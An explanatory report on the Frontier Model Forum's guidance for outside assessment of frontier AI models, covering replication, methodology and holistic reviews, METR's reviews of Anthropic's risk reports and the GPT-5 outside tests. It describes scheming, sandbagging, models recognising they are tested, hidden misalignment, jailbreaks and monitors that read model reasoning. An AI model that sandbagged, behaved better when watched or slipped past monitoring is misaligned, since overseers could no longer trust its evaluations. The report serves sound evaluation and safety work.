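# Frontier Model Forum guidance on third-party assessment of frontier models

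## The Frontier Model Forum and what it has published on outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation through which six American AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) develop and publish shared safety practices. These include third-party assessment, in which people outside a company examine its AI model or the company's claims about the model's safety. The Forum's main text on the subject is a technical report, *Third-Party Assessments*, released on 4 August 2025 after nearly two years of shorter publications on testing. The report covers severe dangers from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or mount advanced cyberattacks, or they could conduct AI research on their own.

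### Members, money and governance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023. The founders wanted to promote safety research and standards along with independent evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). In October 2023 they appointed Chris Meserole as the first executive director and announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. *Publications*, the Forum's dated list of its output, shows no other company joining up to 10 September 2026, and its *Membership* page lists the same six.

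The Forum describes itself in *Our mission* as a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category that covers trade associations. Meserole still leads it, a board of member-company representatives oversees its work, and members' fees fund it. The Forum says it does not lobby, though it answers government consultations and testified at a congressional hearing on AI security in June 2026.

The companies that outsiders would assess also fund and supervise the Forum, which publishes guidance on outside assessment. This has an advantage, since the Forum can ask members' safety staff about practices that aren't public, and it based its early guidance on interviews and workshops with them. But the Forum seems very unlikely to publish a recommendation that its members don't intend to follow. Where its guidance is vague, disagreement among the members is as likely an explanation as lack of evidence.

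To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. For this purpose, a general-purpose model counts as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify even if several newer models beat its own. Applicants must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models carry risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating those risks, and show that their internal reviews can delay or suspend a release. They commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

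As a condition of membership, the Forum asks for evidence that a company supports AI safety research, "including both third-party evaluations and independent studies" of AI's effects on society. The condition sets no minimum number of assessments or level of access, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. A company could meet it and still release its next model without outside testing. The membership criteria also do not oblige members to follow what the Forum publishes.

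### How a frontier AI framework works

Most of the Forum's writing on testing assumes that companies have what it calls a frontier AI framework, a written plan linking tests for dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they trigger. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The Forum noted in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member had published one by February 2026. The plans differ in detail, but they typically start with a capability assessment, followed by a mitigation assessment if the results warrant one.

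Before the capability assessment, the company works with specialists to describe how a harm might occur, for example how a novice might make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires further safeguards or review. Staff test whether the model has reached that threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three assessment methods, each more demanding than the last.

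A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores on standard tests with those of an older model. If the new model does consistently worse on biology tests than a model the company has already judged safe to release, that can be enough to conclude that its biology risk is acceptable too. If the comparison is inconclusive, the company can run a bottleneck assessment. Experts name a skill that a would-be attacker must have to cause harm, such as carrying out laboratory procedures, and testers check whether the model could give a novice that skill. If the model could help a novice past every bottleneck the experts can identify, the company may go on to a threat simulation assessment. Novices attempt a safe stand-in for the dangerous sequence of steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model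 helps.

Much of this depends on judgement. The Forum acknowledged that researchers have no agreed way to turn simulation results into an estimate of real-world risk. It also warned that experts can pick the wrong bottleneck, in which case a model may fail the test and still help an attacker in another way. A team that reuses its own choice of bottleneck will probably repeat the mistake, which is a large part of the case for outside assessment.

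The mitigation assessment begins once a model has crossed a threshold. The company adds mitigations, which are safeguards meant to reduce the risk from a capability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or monitoring how people use it. Staff test how well the safeguards work, and the company decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or to release the model. Some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards for each threshold, while others require a fresh judgement of overall risk once the safeguards are in place. The safeguards are immature, and the Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists the known limitations of each approach it surveys.

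The Forum describes both stages as the work of a company's internal teams, though outsiders can take part in either. During the capability assessment, they might confirm that the company's tests measure the abilities that matter, use other methods to see whether the finding holds, or bring knowledge that the company lacks. During the mitigation assessment, they might check that a safeguard works as intended or attack it to find out how it breaks. A company could complete both stages and release its model without involving any outsiders and still have followed the process that the Forum describes.

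The frameworks also limit what an outsider can check. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The missing thresholds matter most when an assessor is trying to confirm a result. If the framework doesn't state how well a model must perform to reach a threshold, the assessor can check the company's scores but has no fixed standard for checking its conclusion.

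### What the Forum said about outsiders before August 2025

The Forum took up outside assessment gradually, and its early texts treat outsiders mostly as hired help. *What is red teaming?*, published on 24 October 2023, defines red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. It consists mainly of four case studies from the founding companies, in which the role of outsiders varies widely.

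OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022 and brought in 41 researchers and professionals, with backgrounds from chemistry to law, to test early versions of GPT-4 and later ones with safeguards under development. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months of 2023 working with biosecurity experts. Its staff taught the experts to jailbreak the models (get past their safeguards) and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring that covers its public products. Microsoft relied mainly on its own people, with more than 20 testing the unmodified GPT-4 and more than 50 testing Bing Chat, and also gave a small group of national-security specialists access to the model. Google DeepMind's researchers used one language model to generate test questions for another, without outside experts, and about 500,000 of the questions led to offensive replies.

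In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company chose the outsiders and the areas of concern, and used their findings to improve its tests and safeguards. OpenAI summarised the results in its GPT-4 system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. None of the four case studies describes outsiders publishing their own findings.

*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published on 31 July 2024, describes a different role for outside experts. The Forum again advised companies to consult subject experts throughout the life of a test, but it also considered how outside experts could judge the test's quality. Publishing every question would let future models train on the answers and might spread dangerous information, while publishing nothing would leave outsiders unable to evaluate the test. The Forum suggested releasing some of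 the questions and hiding the rest. Outsiders could then critique the company's evidence from a sample of questions, without needing access to the model.

The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published on 20 December 2024, sorts tests by method and by purpose. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. A safeguard evaluation measures what harmful capability remains accessible afterwards. These two types closely match the two stages of a framework. The taxonomy adds almost nothing about outside assessment because the Forum did not discuss who should run which test. But it implies that an outsider can measure maximal capability properly only if the company provides a version of the model that the public never sees.

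*Frontier Capability Assessments*, published on 22 April 2025, was the first in the Forum's series of technical reports on putting frameworks into practice. It explicitly excludes third-party assessment, though the Forum promised to cover some of the omitted topics later. It mentions outside experts only as contractors a company may hire to fill gaps in its skills. It recommends independence within the company, with assessment teams separate from the teams that build the model and, at some companies, additional reviewers who challenge the methods. Reports on risk thresholds and on mitigations followed in June 2025, and the fourth report in the series covered third-party assessment.

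### The report of August 2025

In *Third-Party Assessments* the Forum sorts outside work by what it is for, and names three functions:

- Confirmation: outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning.
- Robustness: outsiders test a safety claim with methods different from the developer's.
- Supplementation: outside experts add skill or capacity to the developer's own assessment.

Of the three functions, supplementation is the oldest idea, since it covers most of what the people OpenAI and Anthropic recruited were doing in 2023. Confirmation extends the 2024 suggestion that experts should be able to judge a test's validity. Robustness departs most from the earlier publications, because it lets the assessor choose and design the tests. The Forum lets each company decide how to combine the functions, based on factors such as how close the model is to a threshold and how much expertise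 the company has in-house.

The Forum's report excludes broader AI auditing practices, general tests of model performance, and assessments of compliance with regulation. It therefore does not explain how an auditor should check that a company obeys a law. It also offers little guidance on checking whether management kept the promises in the company's framework, except promises about how staff tested a model or reasoned from the results. The Forum states that outside assessment can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but does not replace them.

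The Forum's report has less authority than the word "guidance" may suggest. The Forum explains that where the report mentions developers' practices, it mainly describes approaches "used or considered by various FMF members", and that no prescribed standards exist. The report may therefore include practices that a member discussed but never adopted, and the Forum does not attribute practices to particular companies. Readers cannot tell from the text alone which practices members regularly use and which they only considered. To find out, they would have to compare the report with what individual members have disclosed about their own models.

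The Forum attributes the lack of standards to the field being new. It says that few organisations can do this kind of work and that they design their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. This was a fair description of the problem in 2025, but it also suited the Forum's members, who could describe their practices without committing to any of them.

### The follow-on that has not appeared

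Older industries have established terms for testing. Verification usually means checking that a product meets its specification, validation means checking that it serves its intended purpose, and accreditation is formal recognition that a tester is competent. The Forum acknowledged that its three functions might correspond to some of these terms, and said it would work out how in a later publication rather than in the report.

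The mapping would have practical uses. Confirmation, for instance, includes checking both that a result can be reproduced and that the test measured the right thing, which a standards writer would probably treat separately. Without a mapping, a laboratory accredited in another industry cannot easily tell which of the Forum's functions it is already qualified to perform, and a regulator who requires "validation" cannot tell whether a company's confirmatory assessment would count.

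The promised mapping had not appeared by early December 2026. The Forum lists six issue briefs and one technical report published between August 2025 and September 2026, on subjects that include security for AI agents and sharing information about incidents. The closest entry on the list to the mapping is a comment of 12 September 2025 to NIST, the US standards agency, on its outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, based on the capability an attacker gains, the scope of the jailbreak and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The scale could give assessors a common way to grade what they find, but it does not tie the three functions to any existing standard.

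OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google, also Forum members, on a separate standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan who expected the body to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The companies have provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled it on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. It would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), but nobody has yet described its enforcement powers. If it launches, half of the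 Forum's members will be using a separate body to write the kind of standards that the Forum cited as missing in 2025.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 6 December 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards. Four of the six companies belong to the Forum, whose report on outside assessment does not cover auditing.

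## Checking the developer's own evidence

The Frontier Model Forum divides confirmation, the checking of a developer's own tests and reasoning, into three forms. In replication testing, the assessor reruns the developer's tests. In a methodology review, the assessor examines how the developer designed the tests. In a holistic review, the assessor examines the whole argument from the test results to a decision about the model.

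### Replication testing

To replicate a test, the assessor needs the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a version of the model nearly identical to the one the developer tested. The Forum concedes that this is often difficult. It also expects the assessor to understand both AI systems and the danger being tested, so a biologist would help replicate tests for biological weapons and a security specialist those for hacking.

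If the risk is high and resources allow, the assessor might re-run a whole set of tests. More commonly, it re-runs only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The Forum gives the example of a model that falls just below a threshold for autonomous AI research.

Replication gives the assessor a second set of scores and, ideally, an explanation of any difference from the first. According to the Forum, it often exposes subtle faults, such as errors in running the test or an unnoticed bias in the scoring method. Scores can also change considerably with small changes to a prompt's wording or to settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. The Forum names no case in which an outsider found such a fault in a member's tests, so readers can't judge how often this happens.

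Full replication also takes a lot of time and computing power. Companies can't share some tests at all, because the methods would reveal sensitive information or trade secrets, or because the tests depend on infrastructure that they can't share securely. A frontier model's replies vary from run to run, so even a careful repeat won't reproduce the original scores exactly. The Forum acknowledges all of these limits. Secrecy is probably the most serious, because the techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can strongly affect its score and are among the things a company would least like to share.

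At least one member, OpenAI, doesn't present replication of its own tests as a regular part of its outside testing. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of third-party work: independent evaluations, methodology reviews, and sessions in which subject experts probe the model.

### How much a repeat can settle

Suppose a company's framework sets a threshold at 50% correct on a set of 40 tasks, and the company reports that its model solved 18 of them, or 45%. The model is two tasks below the threshold, and the Forum suggests replicating results near a threshold.

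The 40 tasks matter as a sample of the many similar tasks an attacker might want done, so the model's score on them only estimates its success rate across all such tasks. The usual formula puts the standard error of the estimate at √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or about 0.079. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 percentage points, in each direction, from about 30% to 60%. A model with a true success rate of 55%, well over the threshold, would still solve 18 or fewer of the 40 tasks about 13% of the time.

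Suppose an assessor runs the same 40 tasks again. If the model reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails the others, the assessor will get 18 successes again and learn nothing new about how the model does on other tasks. If chance plays a large part in every attempt, the second run adds some information. But even if it counted as 40 fresh attempts and again produced 18 successes, the combined interval would run from about 34% to 56%. In both cases the interval still includes the 50% threshold, so the repeat can't show which side of it the model is on.

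To narrow the interval to plus or minus 5 points, the company would need about 380 tasks (0.45 × 0.55 × (1.96 / 0.05)²). That is more than nine times as many tasks for an interval about a third as wide. Someone would have to write and check the extra 340, and an assessor who wrote them would be building a new test rather than replicating the developer's.

A company could avoid the problem by writing its framework so that only the score on those 40 tasks counts. Repeating the test would then check whether the company had applied its rule correctly. But the rule would matter less, since nobody is worried about those 40 tasks in particular.

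Replication is much better at catching mistakes. Suppose the assessor discovers that the company's marking script rejected five correct answers because of their formatting. The corrected score is 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, and the model has crossed the threshold. A second person found this by running the test and looking at the answers, without needing a larger sample. For a result close to a threshold, this is the main reason to replicate. If the second run agrees with the first, the company learns that it probably didn't make a clerical error, which is useful but much weaker than learning that the model is below the threshold.

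### Methodology review

In a methodology review, the assessor considers whether the company's tests could provide the evidence that the company wants from them. The assessor reads the test specifications, the company's reasons for choosing those tests, the scoring rubrics and the statistical methods, but doesn't run any tests.

Much of the work concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability that leads to harm. A model can answer questions about pathogens because it has learned a lot of general microbiology, and its answers may be little evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon. Many cybersecurity tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The reviewer has to decide whether success shows that the model could carry out a real attack or only that it is good at puzzles.

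Reviewers also look for gaps in coverage. A company might test whether a model knows facts but not whether it can plan over many steps, or might assume that all users are equally skilled. Difficulty matters too, because models may reach the top score on a test that is too easy long before they become dangerous, so the company gets no useful warning. A model can also fail a test that is too hard while already being able to help with simpler kinds of harm.

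The review produces specific recommendations, such as adding test scenarios or making a scoring rubric less subjective. The Forum advises doing the review early, while the company can still change its designs. The guidance doesn't discuss what happens when reviewers find a serious flaw a week before release, when the company would have to either delay the model or release it on evidence it knows to be weak.

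The Forum acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch implementation errors or problems that appear only when the tests run. In the invented example above, a reviewer would have read the marking rule, found it reasonable and never learned that the script was rejecting correct answers. But the same reviewer might well have objected that 40 tasks are too few to place a model on either side of 50%. Someone asked only to repeat the test might not have raised that, so a company learns more from using both forms than from using either one twice.

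### The outside review of gpt-oss

OpenAI used a methodology review when it released gpt-oss in 2025. The gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and train them further. A company can monitor how people use a model on its own service but not on their own computers, and an attacker can train a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI therefore had to estimate how harmful a determined attacker could make gpt-oss.

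Its staff did this with adversarial fine-tuning, in which they acted as attackers and trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could. They wanted to know whether it could reach the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI invited outside assessors to review this work instead of repeating it. The company explained that few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have the infrastructure and technical expertise for experiments of this size. Independent tests would therefore have been unlikely to reveal much about the worst case, and the company thought the assessors' time was better spent checking its claims.

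The review took several weeks. OpenAI gave the assessors details of its fine-tuning approach along with evaluation rollouts (records of what the model did during the tests), and collected their recommendations in a structured form. It changed the final fine-tuning process in response. OpenAI listed the recommendations it adopted in its research paper on the method and in the gpt-oss system card, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

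This is a good model for a review in several respects. The assessors advised OpenAI early enough to affect the experiment, and OpenAI's record lets readers compare the recommendations with what the company did. The rollouts also reduced the usual weakness of a methodology review, since reviewers who read a model's actual answers may notice faults that don't show in a description of the test. OpenAI still decided which recommendations to accept.

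OpenAI's argument for choosing review is convincing on cost, but it doesn't fully answer the safety question. A worst-case claim concerns the most that any attacker could achieve. If OpenAI's staff train a model as hard as they can and it stays below High, they have shown what one team could do with one set of methods. Reviewers can point out weaknesses in those methods, but they would have to try a different approach to show that it also fails. OpenAI might have partly addressed this by running experiments the assessors designed. The stakes were also higher than for an ordinary release, because a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

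OpenAI hopes to use this kind of review in other areas where outsiders can't practically run the tests themselves. The number of such areas may well grow as tests become more expensive, and the company would usually decide what is practical.

### Holistic review and safety cases

A holistic review examines how a company reasons from its evidence to its final judgement about risk. The company has often set out this reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assessor receives each claim with its evidence, its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds, along with the thresholds and acceptance criteria in the company's framework. The Forum gives the example of a claim that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development".

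The assessor works through the argument and looks for steps that don't follow or that depend on unstated assumptions. The Forum lists some common faults. A company may treat the lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger is absent, or cite the results that support its conclusion and dismiss those that don't. It may also use circular reasoning, or assume that attackers lack the skill to use a simple technique. The assessor then writes a judgement and lists the gaps. The Forum thinks these reviews work best when the assessor has plenty of time and can discuss complicated points repeatedly with the developer to clarify them.

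Two reviewers can reasonably reach different judgements, and the Forum acknowledges that the outcome depends on their expertise and approach. It also warns that the documents describe the system as the company intended it, which may differ from how it operates. This matters most for mitigations. A document might describe a monitoring system that flags dangerous behaviour without showing how much that system misses. The review also covers only one point in time, while models and safeguards keep changing. Because reviewers don't attack the system themselves, they are less likely than hands-on testers to find a new way around its defences.

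### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

The most extensive public examples of holistic review are METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic writes long reports arguing that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe, and METR assesses whether the arguments hold.

The first covered a pilot report on sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal misaligned reasoning (reasoning towards ends the developer did not intend) if it was instinctual and not deliberate. Both organisations revised their documents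 during the review.

In March 2026 METR published a review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic changed its report during the review, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic gave METR a fuller version of the report than the public one, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR 2026). METR's view of what the model could do was also influenced by evidence of its own that it had not collected for the review. This included its measurement of the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

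In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe arising from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D). Part of its evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR's sharpest criticism came in May 2026, when it concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and there were problems with Anthropic's framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In summarising the results, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

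METR objected to the argument as well as the data. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but a model could add to the danger well before that point by greatly speeding up AI research. More survey responses would not have fixed this, because the question itself was too narrow.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Relying on the absence of reports comes close to treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which the Forum warns against. It carries some weight here because Anthropic had released the model, and people who had automated a whole field with it would have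 had reasons to publicise that. METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to take account of changes Anthropic planned to make, but still did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion.

Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* of August 2026, covers its models as of July 2026 and makes a more elaborate case. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to cause harm unnoticed). The third is that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to detect. Other claims concern how far Anthropic's safeguards would limit the harm if a model were misaligned.

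The third claim relies on a step that a holistic reviewer has to examine. Anthropic supports the claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received, and its alignment tests. It judges that two of the arguments make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and it concludes that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". That follows if the four arguments are largely independent. If a single cause could undermine several of them, such as models behaving better when they recognise that they are being tested, together they give much weaker support. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its case, that the models may be more aware of evaluations than it believes.

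Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR's conclusion therefore relies mostly on something close to the first claim in Anthropic's argument, and much less on the third or on the claims about safeguards. It is also fragile, since capabilities rise with almost every new model.

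The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher level of risk. The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is an example of the gap between what a developer's documents describe and how its safeguards operate.

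Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic later announced for outside evaluators. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

In August 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same subject as its May review, but drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed with the main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, it disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which Anthropic had revised since its previous report. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed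 it.

The disagreement matters because a company that is wrong about a threshold may put off precautions that its own framework calls for, even if it is right that the present risk is low. Readers can only partly retrace METR's reasoning, because the review accompanied a separate study of research acceleration, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. More access let METR examine the question more closely but didn't produce a clear answer.

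### What an assessor can learn from the developer's method

METR's May review is the best argument for confirmation. METR designed no new test for it, but showed that Anthropic's survey could not support the company's conclusion, found a counting error and identified a route to harm missing from the company's argument. The gpt-oss reviewers also worked from the developer's method, and they got OpenAI to change its experiment. Assessors can do this kind of work without the equipment to train or attack a frontier model.

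Reviewers can assess a company's argument much more easily than they can establish that its conclusion is true. METR's May review judged the quality of Anthropic's argument separately from the level of risk, and METR needed evidence from outside Anthropic's report to judge the risk. A reviewer without its own tests could have concluded only that the report didn't establish its conclusion. Replication has a similar limit, because a second team that gets the same score on the same questions will miss a danger that the questions don't cover.

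Omissions are the hardest to check. Anthropic's seventh claim in the August report is that its threat modelling, meaning its account of how harm could come about, is sufficient. No document in the company's file can prove this, so a reviewer has to think of a route to harm that the company's staff didn't, as METR did in May when it pointed to partial automation. This depends more on the reviewer's imagination and knowledge than on the company's evidence.

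Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the discussion has turned to verification too early. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Researchers have no settled way of measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught a model to do well on them. She would prefer outside investigators to produce new evidence by forming their own hypotheses about the risks and looking for ways to test them, as scientists do, instead of working through a company's safety case.

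Anthropic's eight claims are more structured than Cotra's description suggests, and METR was able to criticise them in detail. But Cotra's objection still applies to their wording. No experiment could show that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" rather than "somewhat unlikely", so two reviewers could accept all the same facts and disagree about whether Anthropic had proved its case. Numerical probabilities would make the disagreement visible but wouldn't give the reviewers a way to resolve it.

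Cotra understates how useful it is to check a bad argument before a company acts on it. Companies are already releasing models based on these arguments. A reviewer can find a miscounted survey response or an unsupported inference today, while better measurements of loss-of-control risk may take years.

The Forum's advice is compatible with much of this. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold, and that a model approaching or exceeding one may benefit from assessors also using their own methods. On METR's reading, Anthropic's models may have passed an early warning threshold by July 2026. If so, the Forum's advice would favor more than confirmation for those models.

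## Testing with the assessor's own methods, and hiring in expertise

A robustness assessment can catch dangers that the developer's own tests miss, because the outside assessor chooses its own methods. The Frontier Model Forum divides this work into open-ended assessment, in which the assessor looks for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and adversarial testing, in which it tries to get past the model's safeguards.

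### Open-ended assessment

The Forum names two organisations that do open-ended assessment. METR has its own tasks and scoring criteria for testing whether a model can do AI research autonomously. Apollo Research specialises in detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer or user did not give it.

Different methods tend to fail in different ways. If a company's quiz and an outsider's hands-on task both indicate that a model can't help with an attack, one badly designed test can't explain both results. The Forum says such agreement strengthens confidence, and that a newly discovered risk can lead a company to revise its safety strategy. But agreement is weaker evidence if the model recognises that both are tests and behaves differently than it otherwise would.

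Both teams might also fail to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. An outsider who gets a model to complete a dangerous task has shown that the model can do it, but if the outsider fails, the model may be incapable or the outsider may not have tried the right approach. The Forum warns that assessors' methods vary in quality, that few people have both elicitation skill and deep knowledge of a danger, and that developing new tests takes a lot of time.

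The Forum also allows a company's own staff to do open-ended assessment, if they know the field and are sufficiently independent of the teams that test models and build safeguards. This is odd in guidance on third-party assessment. Such staff may well catch errors, but a company that relied only on them would have no outside assessment.

### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, the assessor acts like someone who wants to misuse the model. The Forum advises matching the attack to the release. If only a few customers will have the model, testers should concentrate on what skilled attackers could do with considerable effort. If it will be widely available, they should also test what an unskilled user could get through persistence. The Forum reports that training a model to refuse often changes its behaviour only superficially and leaves the harmful capability accessible.

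A successful attack is concrete evidence that a safeguard has a weakness, and specialists may find weaknesses that a fixed set of test questions would miss. But manual testing is slow, simulated conditions differ from real ones, and even expert teams may overlook an attack. The Forum adds that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release. One reason is that users can together spend far more time on attacks than any outside team is likely to spend before a release. If a million users each spent one minute trying to get around a safeguard, they would put in more than 16,000 hours.

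### Supplementation

In supplementation, outsiders design tests for the company's use, usually because they know a field such as virology or offensive security better than its staff do. They may also bring in methods from other industries. The Forum says supplementation is "not typically about examining an internal assessment".

OpenAI used a lot of outside expertise in preparing GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to OpenAI, the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific helped write questions and marking rubrics covering the stages of creating a biological threat. For another test, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and turned each into three troubleshooting questions. Twelve other experts then took the test to provide a human baseline. OpenAI probably couldn't have written these questions alone, since they depended on hands-on experience that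 isn't available online.

The scientists who wrote the questions improved OpenAI's evidence but had no role in judging its conclusions, so they would not have been in a position to notice a wrong one. OpenAI chose to run the test, ran it, and took the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% as its indicative threshold.

The same test can serve either purpose, depending on who runs it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. OpenAI drew on SecureBio's expertise when it ran 350 of the questions itself. SecureBio also ran the test separately on GPT-5, along with other tests of its own, and so could have found that OpenAI's result was wrong.

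The Forum counts all of this as third-party assessment. A company that hired biologists to write its test questions could truthfully report third-party assessment, even if nobody outside had examined its safety claims. The Forum says that effective assessments share "independence of judgment" whatever their function, but also that supplementation depends on smooth integration with internal teams. An expert who works closely with a company's staff can give it frank advice, but that advice isn't an independent test.

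### The outside tests of GPT-5

The GPT-5 system card reports that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours attacking the model. OpenAI designed many of these campaigns itself, so the totals are a poor measure of how much independent testing took place. The most detailed results on what the model could do, or how it tended to behave, came from four organisations that ran their own tests. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, also evaluated the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, but the card gives no scores from that work.

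METR spent three weeks on the model and measured its time horizon. To calculate this, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. METR put GPT-5's at about 2 hours 15 minutes, against 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The 95% interval ran from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, which includes the estimate for o3. When METR tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a similarly wide interval.

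METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to copy itself and operate beyond human control. It expected this to remain true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

The time horizon alone couldn't support these conclusions, because a model might deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. METR therefore had an automated monitor read the model's reasoning in 789 runs, and it found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff also read some of the runs and saw that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and once named the exact task. METR then gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", which asked, for instance, whether training had given the model reasons to hide its thinking. METR's *Progress Report June-August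 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers with increasing METR's confidence in the results, so METR's conclusion relied partly on what OpenAI told it, even though METR chose its own method.

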